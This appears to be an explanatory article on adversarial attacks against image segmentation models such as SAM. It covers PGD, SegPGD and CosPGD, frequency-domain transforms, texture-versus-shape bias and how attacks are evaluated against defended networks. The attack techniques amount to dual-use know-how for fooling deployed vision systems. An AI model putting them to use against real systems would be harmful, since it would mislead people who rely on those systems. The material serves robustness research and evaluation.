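# Why adversarial attacks leave edges and textures visible to segmentation models, and what frequency-domain methods change

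## Segmentation, adversarial perturbations and image frequencies

Image segmentation divides a picture into regions, pixel by pixel, so that a program can tell road from pavement or find the tumour in a scan. Neural networks now do most segmentation. Like other neural networks, they can produce badly wrong output when someone changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the added pattern an adversarial perturbation.

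Adversarial perturbations sometimes only partly succeed against segmentation models. In *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery*, Song, Luo and Wan (2025) tried to make a photograph look empty to the widely used Segment Anything Model (SAM), so that any later tampering would stand out. With standard attacks, object contours and patches of texture stayed visible in the model's output. Song and colleagues attributed this to the image's high-frequency content, the places where brightness changes quickly from one pixel to the next. Like several other groups, they responded by shaping the perturbation by frequency.

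### What a segmentation model outputs

Semantic segmentation, the older kind, assigns each pixel a class from a fixed list, such as road, car and person. The network scores every class at every pixel and picks the one with the highest score. ADE20K, a dataset that many attack papers use, has 150 classes. The natural way to attack a semantic segmentation model is to push pixels into a wrong class, which is called label flipping.

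A promptable segmentation model takes an image and a prompt, such as a click on an object or a box around it, and returns a mask, which is a grid of ones and zeros that marks the object's pixels without naming the object. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAM, the best-known example, together with a dataset of 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. Meta has since released SAM2 and SAM3. Because a promptable model has no class list, an attacker can't make it predict the wrong label and needs another goal. The attack in *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) aims to remove the mask, so that the same click returns an empty mask or a much smaller one.

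### From image to mask in SAM

SAM first rescales the image and pads the shorter side to get 1024×1024 pixels. Its image encoder, a large transformer, then produces a 64×64 grid of vectors, each with 256 numbers. Each vector corresponds to a block of 16×16 pixels, but also carries information from elsewhere in the image. The encoder uses most of the model's computation and runs once per image.

The prompt encoder turns a click into a 256-number vector that records the click's position and whether it marks the object or the background. It turns a box into two vectors, one for the top-left corner and one for the bottom-right.

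Both sets of vectors go to the mask decoder, a much smaller network. Two rounds of attention pass information in both directions between the prompt vectors and the image grid. The decoder then enlarges the grid to 256×256, condenses the prompt side into a single vector, and takes the dot product of that vector with the one at each location, producing one number for each. Enlarging this grid of numbers to the size of the picture gives the confidence map.

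In the last step, SAM thresholds the scores at zero, assigning pixels above zero to the mask and the rest to the background. Because a single click can be ambiguous (it could mean a shirt or the person wearing it), SAM produces three candidate masks and estimates the quality of each. Mintun and colleagues call this estimate a "confidence score", which is confusing because it is one number per mask and is unrelated to the confidence map. According to the survey *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025), many later variants build on the same way of processing prompts.

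The encoder finishes before any prompt arrives, so a perturbation that damages the 64×64 grid can spoil the response to every prompt. The threshold later discards much of the information in the scores. If an attack pushes the scores inside a cup down to −10 but those along its rim only to −2, the mask is empty and the attack has succeeded by the standard of mask removal, but the cup is still visible in the confidence map. Song and colleagues pursue a stricter goal, flattening, in which every score in the map approaches the same constant.

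### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ the network's fixed weights, $y$ the correct output and $L$ the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is.

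The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so a pixel with little influence on the loss moves as far as one with a lot. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that this is the best possible move if the loss is roughly linear and the only limit is on the largest change to any one pixel. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves per step. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has left the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original image back into it.

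The perturbation budget, ε, defines that permitted set. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. Zhang and colleagues used this budget with ten steps of 2/255. Four upward steps take the pixel to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The remaining steps are still useful because the gradient changes as the image changes, and later steps may need to move the pixel in the other direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step predecessor of PGD, applies the full change of ε at once, so it cannot correct the direction afterwards.

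The formula increases the loss at each step. In a targeted attack, the loss measures the distance to the target, so the attacker flips the sign to reduce the loss instead. Zhang and colleagues did this with a target score of −10, which is about what SAM gives to ordinary background.

Perturbation budgets vary between papers. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) allowed 10/255 in *DarkSAM*, Zhang and colleagues allowed 8/255, and Song and colleagues allowed 16/255 for their own method. A larger budget makes an attack easier and the perturbation easier to see, so results at different budgets are not directly comparable.

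There is some reason to expect PGD to be hard to beat. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. But they were attacking classifiers of small images, where the loss concerns a single label. A segmentation loss combines the errors of many thousands of pixels, and it can reach an extreme value because the interiors of objects have collapsed while their thin outlines persist. (Variants of PGD for segmentation, such as SegPGD, change how much each pixel counts.)

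### Measuring the damage

Attack papers mostly report intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that lie in at least one of them. If the reference mask has 10 pixels, the mask after the attack has 6, and 4 pixels lie in both, the union is 12 and the IoU is 4/12, or 0.33. A lower IoU means a stronger attack. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this value over many masks, or over classes in semantic segmentation.

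Scores for attacks on SAM depend on the reference mask. Zhang and colleagues compared SAM's output after the attack with its own output before, so the score without an attack is 1.0. With their best loss, FGSM lowered it to 0.4807 and ten-step PGD to 0.0487. Zhou and colleagues compared SAM's output with the datasets' annotations instead. By that measure, SAM prompted with a click reaches an mIoU of only 65.39% on ADE20K before any attack. They define attack success as the drop in mIoU, so a success rate of 64.96% on that dataset means the attack removed nearly all of the original mIoU, leaving 0.43%.

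mIoU is a poor measure of whether contours survive an attack. Suppose an attack erases all of a square object 100 pixels wide except an outline one pixel thick. The outline contains 396 of the object's 10,000 pixels, so the IoU is about 0.04, slightly below the 0.0487 that PGD achieved against SAM. An mIoU close to zero is therefore compatible with legible outlines, and contours that stay below the threshold do not affect the score at all.

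### What the attacker knows

PGD as described computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through a set of training images. For each image the classifier still got right, they added the smallest extra change to the pattern that would fool it, then projected the sum back within the size limit. With a limit of 10 grey levels, their patterns changed the label of about 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network.

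Universal attacks on SAM are harder because the same pattern has to work on unseen images and under unseen prompts. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SAM Meets UAP* that the usual image-centric optimisation framework fails to produce such a pattern.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker is assumed to have. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Papers on segmentation use "white-box" more loosely to mean access to the weights, and therefore to the gradients. This access is realistic for SAM because Meta published the weights. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker has those weights but not the users' images or prompts.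 They call this "quasi-black-box", though it is closer to gray-box in NIST's terms.

In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks access to the real target computes a perturbation on a similar model, image or prompt and hopes that it also works on the target. Zhang and colleagues measured transfer between prompts, using clicks at different points in an image. A perturbation computed against one click left an mIoU of 0.4234 when they clicked elsewhere. The mIoU fell to 0.1247 when they computed the perturbation against 100 clicks, and to 0.0971 with 400. A perturbation computed against a single prompt seems to concentrate on the region around it.

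### Splitting an image by frequency

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky is low-frequency, gravel and hair are high-frequency, and a sharp edge contains a wide range of frequencies. Three reversible transforms separate an image by frequency.

The Fourier transform writes the image as a sum of waves, each of which spans the entire picture. Take the row of four pixels

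40, 40, 40, 120

The transform gives the row's constant part a strength of 240 (the sum of the pixels) and every other frequency a strength of 80. Moving the bright pixel to the front of the row changes the phases (how far each wave is shifted) but not the strengths. The strengths therefore show how much fine detail there is, but not where it is. The cosine transform is similar but uses only cosine waves and real numbers. JPEG compression applies it to blocks of 8×8 pixels, so the results show roughly where in the image the detail is.

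A wavelet transform (DWT) keeps track of location throughout. The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes pixels in pairs and replaces each pair with its average and half its difference. (Most software multiplies both by √2, which changes nothing essential.) For the same row:

| Pair | Average (coarse) | Half-difference (detail) |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 40, 120 | 80 | 40 |

The flat pair has a detail value of zero. The pair that straddles the step has a detail value of 40, and its place in the list shows where the step is. Average minus detail gives back the first pixel of a pair, and average plus detail gives back the second. A single round misses a step that falls between two pairs. In the row 40, 40, 120, 120, both detail values are zero, and the step appears only after a second round on the averages, 40 and 120. This is one reason to use several levels, or longer wavelets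 whose windows overlap.

An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels can raise one pixel of a pair by 8 and lower its neighbour by 8. This leaves the average unchanged and shifts the detail by 8. In the flat pair, the shift creates detail where there was none, and at the step it changes the detail from 40 to 32 or 48. A perturbation of this size can change what the network computes from a strong edge, but it cannot erase the edge from the picture.

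In two dimensions, the transform filters both rows and columns. Zhou and colleagues write the four resulting sub-bands as $\mathcal{L}x\mathcal{L}^T$, $\mathcal{L}x\mathcal{H}^T$, $\mathcal{H}x\mathcal{L}^T$ and $\mathcal{H}x\mathcal{H}^T$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the averaging (low-pass) filter and $\mathcal{H}$ is the differencing (high-pass) filter. The left-hand filter works down the columns and the right-hand one along the rows.

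| Sub-band | Down the columns | Along the rows | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | average | average | A half-size, blurred copy of the image |
| LH | average | difference | Changes from left to right, so vertical edges |
| HL | difference | average | Changes from top to bottom, so horizontal edges |
| HH | difference | difference | Diagonal detail, corners and checkerboard-like texture |

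Some authors swap the names LH and HL, but the word "high-frequency" causes more confusion. Zhou and colleagues reserve it for HH, which they identify with texture, and call LH and HL mid-frequency. Under that definition, a straight vertical edge is not high-frequency. Differencing along the rows gives the same result in every row, so differencing that result down the columns gives zero. A perturbation confined to HH would leave the edge's coefficients unchanged.

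## How segmentation models use edges, textures and frequency bands

The confusion over "high-frequency" involves both the naming of sub-bands and the classification of an object's outline. Song and colleagues count edges as high-frequency, along with textures, whereas Zhou and colleagues assign an object's general outline to the low frequencies. A sharp outline has energy in every band.

### The frequency content of an edge

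Take a row of alternating black and white bars with sharp edges between them. If black is −1 and white is 1, the Fourier transform writes the row as

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots\right)$$

The first wave, which has the same period as the bars, carries 81% of the energy (the square of the strength), and the next carries 9%. So a pattern made only of flat areas and sharp edges still has most of its energy at its lowest frequency. The wave $\sin nx$ has only $1/n$ of the first wave's strength but oscillates $n$ times as fast, so every wave adds the same amount to the slope at the edge. Removing the higher waves therefore leaves the edge in place but turns it into a gentle ramp.

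The waves also have to line up so that, at each edge, they all cross zero at the same point and in the same direction. Shifting each wave by a random amount leaves the strengths unchanged but turns the edges into an irregular ripple. The energy in each band is therefore not enough to tell an edge from a texture.

Texture has no fixed frequency band either. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels have a frequency of 1/16 of a cycle per pixel, an eighth of the maximum of 1/2. If the photograph is shrunk to a quarter of its width, the same stripes repeat every 4 pixels, which is half the maximum frequency. SAM resizes every image to the same size, so the frequency of a brick wall's texture depends on how many bricks fit across the frame.

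*FGD2HF* (2026), a paper on a wavelet-based segmentation network, reports that the low-frequency band of the Haar transform held 98.68% of the energy in photographs from the SBD dataset, 99.08% in ADE20K and 99.83% in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. An image rebuilt from the low band alone kept its coarse structure, with some blurring around object boundaries. These percentages don't measure how useful each band is for segmentation, since a uniform grey picture has all its energy in the low band but contains nothing to segment.

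### From pixels to patches

SAM's encoder first cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch holds 768 numbers. The first layer multiplies them by learned weights and, in the smallest version of SAM, outputs 768 numbers per patch. In principle, this step doesn't have to lose any information, even though the grid is 16 times coarser in each direction.

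Chen, Gu and Fu (2024), in *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing*, give a formula that captures this. Their equivalent sampling rate is

$$\mathrm{ESR} = \min\left(K, \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{out}}}{C_{\text{in}}}}\right) \times \frac{1}{\text{stride}}$$

where $K$ is the width of the window that the layer reads, $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are the number of values per location before and after, and the stride is the distance between windows. For SAM's first layer, $K$ and the stride are both 16 and $\sqrt{768/3}$ is 16, so the rate is 1, which corresponds to one sample per pixel. The formula only gives the capacity of a layer. The trained weights may still discard fine detail.

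Converting each patch to a vector changes where the detail is stored. An edge that was an arrangement of pixels becomes a set of values inside one patch's vector. Suppose a checkerboard repeats every 8 pixels, and every patch it fills looks the same. Those patches all get the same vector until the model adds information about position, so the fine texture becomes a flat area in the grid of vectors, called a feature map. A low-pass filter inside the network acts on the feature map, so it does not necessarily remove fine texture from the image.

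For each image patch, SAM's encoder outputs only 256 numbers, a third of the number of pixel values it receives, so it has to compress the image somewhat.

### Downsampling and aliasing

Many other segmentation networks shrink the feature map in several steps, often by half each time. If a layer simply keeps every second value, a pattern that is too fine for the new grid turns into a different pattern. The row

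1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

repeats every 3 pixels. Keeping every second value gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which repeats every 6 pixels of the original. This effect is aliasing. It affects every frequency above half the sampling rate, a limit known as the Nyquist frequency.

Chen and colleagues defined an aliasing score as the share of a feature map's energy above that limit. They sorted errors near object boundaries into three kinds: false responses (boundaries predicted where there are none), merging mistakes (real boundaries the model missed), and displacements (boundaries predicted in slightly the wrong place). All three increased with the aliasing score. Displacements were concentrated where the score was high, while the other two were more common where it was fairly low.

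They then tested whether removing the aliasing would help, using Cityscapes images and UPerNet, a semantic segmentation network, with a convolutional encoder. Boundary IoU counts only pixels near object boundaries.

| Filter before downsampling | Aliasing score | mIoU | Boundary IoU | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 78.1 | 61.8 | 26.9 |
| 3×3 blur | 0.27% | 78.8 | 62.3 | 26.5 |
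| 7×7 blur | 0.14% | 78.2 | 61.7 | 27.2 |
| Sharp cut-off at the Nyquist frequency | 0 | 79.3 | 62.6 | 25.9 |

The formula above determines which frequencies the sharp cut-off removes. An older rule based on the stride alone removes more frequencies and reached an mIoU of only 78.6, so some of the detail between the two limits was useful. The larger blur also did worse than the smaller one, which Chen and colleagues attribute to blurred boundary detail.

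The gains are consistent but small. Removing all measurable aliasing lowered the displacement error from 26.9 to 25.9, so aliasing seems to cause only a small part of the errors at boundaries. The correlation between aliasing and these errors is probably stronger than the causal effect, because boundaries are rich in high frequencies and also hard to segment for other reasons, such as low contrast.

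### Attention as averaging

SAM's encoder keeps its 64×64 grid throughout and exchanges information between patches by attention. An attention layer replaces each patch's vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from that patch and others. The weights are positive and add up to one.

Averaging patches shrinks the differences between them. Suppose two patches have the values 0 and 10, and each new value is 0.8 times the patch's own value plus 0.2 times the other's. The values become 2 and 8 after one round, and 3.2 and 6.8 after two. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* that repeating this kind of averaging indefinitely leaves only the mean, so they call attention a low-pass filter.

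Wang and colleagues define "high-frequency" much more broadly than usual. It covers everything except the mean, so even a slow fade from one side of the picture to the other counts. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a single layer removes fine detail before coarse detail. Transformers also add each layer's input back to its output through a skip connection. Wang and colleagues found that this can stop the detail from vanishing, although they expect the detail to become increasingly diluted with depth.

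*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) took the Fourier transform of feature maps inside image classifiers. Attention layers almost always weakened the highest frequencies, except early in the network, where they strengthened them. The layers between the attention layers, which process each patch separately, also strengthened the highest frequencies. The final feature map depends on the balance between the two kinds of layer.

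Park and Kim also added random noise to the images, one narrow frequency band at a time. The transformer was vulnerable to low-frequency noise, while ResNet, a convolutional network, was vulnerable to high-frequency noise. This experiment is more relevant to adversarial attacks because it changes frequencies in the image itself. But a classifier gives one label for the whole image and doesn't have to locate boundaries, so the result may not carry over to segmentation. Park and Kim also inferred that attention favours shape and convolution favours texture, which again assumes that shape is low-frequency and texture is high-frequency.

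The frequencies in an image are loosely related to those in a network's features. *FSANet* (2026), which describes another segmentation network, reports a test on 250 clean and degraded images using an encoder with fixed weights. The high-frequency energy of the feature map selectively followed that of the image. In a separate measurement on 100 images, blur and JPEG compression removed high-frequency energy, while noise, rain and low light added it.

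### Back to pixels in the decoder

SAM's decoder turns the values in each vector back into positions. It computes 256×256 scores, each covering 4×4 pixels of the input, and interpolates between them to give every pixel a score. The mask's boundary lies where the score crosses zero. If two neighbouring scores are −3 and 1, that happens three quarters of the way from the first to the second. The boundary can therefore fall at any pixel, but a strand of hair one pixel wide doesn't get its own computed score.

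SAM computes its scores at a quarter of the input resolution, so a row has 256 scores where the image has 1024 pixels. A row of 256 scores can represent at most 128 cycles across the picture, compared with 512 for the pixels. The contours that Song and colleagues saw in confidence maps after an attack therefore can't be the image's finest detail passing straight through the network. SAM computed them from whatever information the encoder had kept.

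### Texture and shape in SAM

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding Segment Anything Model* that SAM relies more on texture than on outlines. This is the opposite of what we would expect if attention favours shape.

One experiment tested SAM on a photograph of a cat reduced to single cues. In the texture-only version, one pattern filled the cat and another filled the background, such as stripes and a checkerboard, leaving no clear colour contrast along the boundary. SAM's mask was nearly as good as for the original photograph. The shape-only version kept the boundary but had the same texture on both sides, and the mask was worse. A drawing of the edges gave an even worse mask.

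Next they put the two cues in conflict. One image combined the outline of a cat with a bear-shaped region visible only through a change of pattern. In most of their examples, SAM's mask followed the patterned region rather than the outline, although the outline still affected the mask where the two overlapped.

The evidence consists of example pictures. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues gave no IoU scores and did not state how many images they tried, so we cannot tell how often SAM follows the texture rather than the drawn line. The examples do show that a change of pattern can be enough for SAM to find a boundary, even without a clear step in brightness or colour. They do not fully support the subtitle's claim that SAM is "biased towards texture rather than shape", because the experiment compares a patterned region with a drawn line, and the picture also contains the bear's shape, which SAM's mask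 reproduces.

Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025) concluded in *TextureSAM* that SAM2 has a shape bias. They tested it on 256 photographs whose reference masks follow changes in texture, and on a synthetic dataset with textures but no objects. They prompted SAM2 with a grid of points covering the whole image instead of a single click. They also trained a version of SAM2, called TextureSAM, on ADE20K images in which they had replaced the textures of objects.

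Cohen and colleagues scored the masks in two ways. They compared individual masks with the reference, and they also joined all the predicted masks that overlap a reference region and compared the combined mask. TextureSAM found almost nothing with SAM2's default settings, so they used a denser grid of points and a much lower threshold for accepting masks. They tested the original SAM2 with both the default and the changed settings.

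| Model | Photographs, single masks | Photographs, joined masks | Synthetic, single masks | Synthetic, joined masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2, default settings | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| SAM2, changed settings | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| TextureSAM, mild training | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

(All values are mIoU.)

On single masks, TextureSAM was clearly better. On joined masks, the original SAM2 with the changed settings did as well on the photographs and better on the synthetic images. SAM2's main problem seems to be that it cuts a textured area into pieces, for example by outlining each pebble on a beach. The joined scores suggest that these pieces mostly stay within the area's boundary, but joining favors models that produce many small masks, since one-pixel masks could be joined to match any region perfectly.

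The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues showed examples in which a change of texture marked a boundary for their model. Cohen and colleagues found that their model often failed to segment a textured area as one region. Both can be true of the same model, and the studies also used different models and kinds of prompt.

The peer-reviewed version, *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement* (Cohen, Meivar and colleagues, 2026), keeps the conclusion about shape bias and adds aerial, satellite and metallographic images. Retraining nearly doubled SAM2's mIoU where the annotations followed texture boundaries, so the bias depends at least partly on training. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) also suggests that training matters. Models trained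 only on synthetic images relied more on texture than models trained on real ones, though the effect of changing the training images varied with the architecture. To test shape on its own, that study used edge-enhancing diffusion, which smooths the inside of regions but stops at strong edges. An ordinary low-pass filter would have blurred the edges along with the texture.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also raises doubts about cue-conflict tests in general. It examined the standard set of images for classifiers, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed poorly about which texture they saw, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A cleaner set of images raised the score to 0.79. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues adapted the method with simple stripes and checkerboards, so ambiguous textures are less of a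 concern there than the small number of examples.

### Does SAM tell regions apart by frequency?

Song and colleagues justify their frequency-aware method partly by claiming that SAM identifies regions from distinct features, which are "often characterized by their frequency components". They cite DarkSAM and a paper on attacks that transfer from SAM to models built on it. DarkSAM cites the texture-bias study as its inspiration for disrupting high frequencies. A finding about texture thus became a claim about high frequencies, and then one about frequency components in general.

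The texture-bias study cannot support the last two steps because it includes no frequency filtering and does not compare high frequencies with low ones. It describes the striped and checkerboard patterns as alternating "in high frequency", so both sides of the boundary are high-frequency. The competing outline is a thin line, which also has plenty of high-frequency energy.

In a weak sense, the claim is true anyway, because almost any two regions that look different will differ somewhere in their frequency content. For example, apart from average brightness, vertical stripes one pixel wide fall entirely into the LH sub-band, and a one-pixel checkerboard falls entirely into HH. The case for attacking high frequencies requires a stronger claim, that SAM depends on them more than on other frequencies.

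*SAMwave* (2025), a paper on adapting SAM to new tasks, tested the adapted model with high-frequency features of the image and, by inverting the filter, with low-frequency ones. The difference in performance was "marginal". The paper attributes this to the fixed Fourier filter, which can't adjust to different images, and proposes wavelets instead. That may be right, but the same result would also be expected if both bands contain usable information about boundaries. In either case, the comparison measures what helps when retraining SAM, which may differ from what the original model relies on.

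A more direct test would filter the image without changing the model. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It removed all frequencies above or below a cut-off and recorded the cut-off at which the answer changed. The models were sensitive to the loss of high frequencies, but removing low frequencies also caused errors over a wide range of cut-offs. The models' preference for the original answer usually weakened well before the answer changed. An equivalent test for SAM would keep the click fixed, filter the image at a series of cut-offs, and compare the mask and confidence map with the originals.

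## Where standard gradient attacks fall short on segmentation

A segmentation model makes a separate decision at every pixel, often more than 100,000 per image, and a gradient attack has to change all of them with a single perturbation. This is difficult whichever frequencies the model relies on. PGD's success depends on the attacker's goal.

| Goal | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Label flipping | Every pixel gets a wrong class or lands on the wrong side of the mask |
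| Mask removal for one prompt | Every score is below zero for the prompt used in the attack |
| Failure for all prompts | The mask is wrong whichever prompt the user gives |
| Flattening | All scores in the confidence map approach the same constant |

PGD almost completely removes a mask when the attacker knows the prompt, and it changes most labels in undefended models. It therefore fails on segmentation only for some goals and some models.

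An attack can also change every label without moving an object's outline. Suppose an image contains only a road and a car, and the attack makes the model label every road pixel "car" and every car pixel "road". Accuracy and mIoU are both zero, but the car's outline is still in the same place.

### Why wrong pixels dominate the gradient

To use PGD on semantic segmentation, attackers usually add up the cross-entropy loss over all pixels:

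$$L = \sum_i L_i, \qquad L_i = -\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct class at pixel $i$. This loss has no upper limit. Lowering $p_i$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the pixel's loss, even though the pixel was already misclassified and the prediction doesn't change.

When attacking a classifier, raising the loss on a prediction that is already wrong doesn't matter, because the attack has already succeeded. In segmentation, the total loss can keep rising while the number of wrong pixels stays the same. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked both quantities while attacking PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation network, and found that pixels that were already wrong accounted for most of the total loss.

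Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, show how strongly each pixel affects the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of one pixel's loss with respect to its $K$ class scores, and $p$ is the probability of the correct class, then

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|g\|^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

Both bounds grow as $p$ falls, so the most badly wrong pixels have the most influence.

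A small example shows how this can misdirect a step. Suppose a two-class model already misclassifies pixel A, with $p = 0.01$, but still classifies pixel B correctly, with $p = 0.9$. Suppose also that brightening one spot in the image would lower A's correct-class score and raise B's by the same amount. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct-class score is $p - 1$, so A contributes 0.99 in favour of brightening and B only 0.10 in favour of darkening. PGD therefore brightens the spot, and it takes a full step because it keeps only the sign of the gradient. This lowers A's score further, which doesn't help the attack because A is already misclassified, and makes B harder to misclassify.

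### Changing how much each pixel counts

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, splits the pixels into correct and wrong ones at every step and gives the two groups different weights:

$$L^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} L_i \;+\; \lambda_t \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. At the first step $\lambda$ is zero and only correct pixels count. By the last step it is just under one half, and the two groups have almost equal weight. (*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, describes SegPGD as giving wrong pixels the higher weight near the end, which this formula never does.) In the example above, with 100 steps and fixed probabilities, B would outweigh A for the first 19 steps.

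An earlier attack, Dense Adversary Generation, left misclassified pixels out of the loss throughout, but such pixels can become correct again as the perturbation changes. Gu and colleagues tried constant weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for misclassified pixels, and the rising schedule beat all of them. Whether the weight rose linearly, logarithmically or exponentially made little difference.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the split with a continuous weight. If $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the vector of all class probabilities at a pixel, the loss is

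$$L = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\|\mathbf{p}_i\|}\,L_i$$

The fraction used as a weight is the cosine similarity between the model's prediction and the correct answer, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. It is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one. The weight of a pixel near the decision boundary no longer jumps between two values when its predicted label changes. In a test on DeepLabV3, another convolutional network, the gradient changed direction between steps less often than under PGD or SegPGD. The weight also works for tasks where predictions aren't simply right or wrong, such as estimating the motion between two video frames.

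Croce and colleagues tested two other losses. Masked cross-entropy ignores misclassified pixels, even though they may become correct again later in the attack. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions, has a gradient that shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches zero. Croce and colleagues note that this is undesirable in image classification, because a very confident wrong prediction gives no gradient and is hard to correct. In an attack on segmentation, it is useful because pixels that are already confidently misclassified stop influencing the gradient.

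For pixels A and B, the losses give the following contributions. The CosPGD row treats the weight as a constant within each step.

| Loss | A (wrong, $p = 0.01$) | B (correct, $p = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, step 1 of 100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, step 100 of 100 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| CosPGD | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.02 | 0.03 |

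### How much the new losses gain

Plain PGD already badly degrades undefended models. When Gu and colleagues attacked PSPNet on VOC with a budget of 8/255, its mIoU fell from 76.64% to 5.21% after ten steps and to 3.37% after 100. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it fell from 73.98% to 0.27% after 100 steps.

Agnihotri and colleagues compared the three attacks after 100 steps. SegFormer, in the last two rows, is a transformer.

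| Model and dataset | Budget | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 8/255 | 3.72 | 0.83 | 0.0002 |
| DeepLabV3, VOC | 8/255 | 7.01 | 2.15 | 0.005 |
| SegFormer, ADE20K | 8/255 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| SegFormer, ADE20K | 2/255 | 3.30 | 2.19 | 1.37 |

(All values are mIoU in percent.)

DeepLabV3 had an mIoU of 76.17% before the attack, which PGD lowered by about 69 points and CosPGD by about 76. Gu and colleagues measured 2.85% for 100-step PGD on their own DeepLabV3, also on VOC with the same budget and step size. These two PGD results differ by almost as much as SegPGD's gain over PGD in the table, so small differences between papers mean little.

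PGD's weakness is clearer in the pixel accuracy. After 100 steps on DeepLabV3, PGD left mean accuracy at 24.13%, compared with 9.25% for SegPGD and 0.16% for CosPGD. An example image from Agnihotri and colleagues suggests why. Under PGD and SegPGD, the model gave most of the image a single label, which was the correct label for one of the real regions. That region stayed correct through 40 steps of either attack, while CosPGD changed it to a third label. In this example a whole region survived, unlike the thin contours that Song and colleagues describe.

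More steps did not help PGD on DeepLabV3, whose mIoU was 7.02% after ten steps and 7.01% after 100. Better perturbations existed within the budget. Those made with 20 steps of PGD on PSPNet lowered DeepLabV3's mIoU to 5.11%, while 20 steps on DeepLabV3 itself lowered it only to 6.84%. Perturbations made for another model usually do less damage, so this result suggests a problem with PGD's search rather than resistance in the model.

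On models with a defence, the number of steps matters much more. The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on Cityscapes with three-step PGD attacks. Ten steps of PGD reduced its mIoU to 28.79%, but 100 steps reduced it to 3.95%, so an evaluation that stopped at ten would have made the model look fairly robust. On the VOC version, 100 steps of PGD reduced mIoU to 13.89%, and 100 steps of SegPGD reduced it to 9.67%. When training used seven-step attacks, the difference was smaller, with 16.97% under PGD and 16.20% under SegPGD.

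### An ensemble for testing defended models

Croce and colleagues wanted an evaluation that would not overestimate a model's robustness. They changed the loss, but the search sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used, so they also started with a larger perturbation budget and reduced it in stages. For a final budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, the attack spends 90 steps at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255, projecting the perturbation into the smaller range at each reduction. With the same total number of steps, this schedule beat both a single long run and three restarts in almost every case. By contrast, on the classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, PGD reached nearly the same loss from every starting point.

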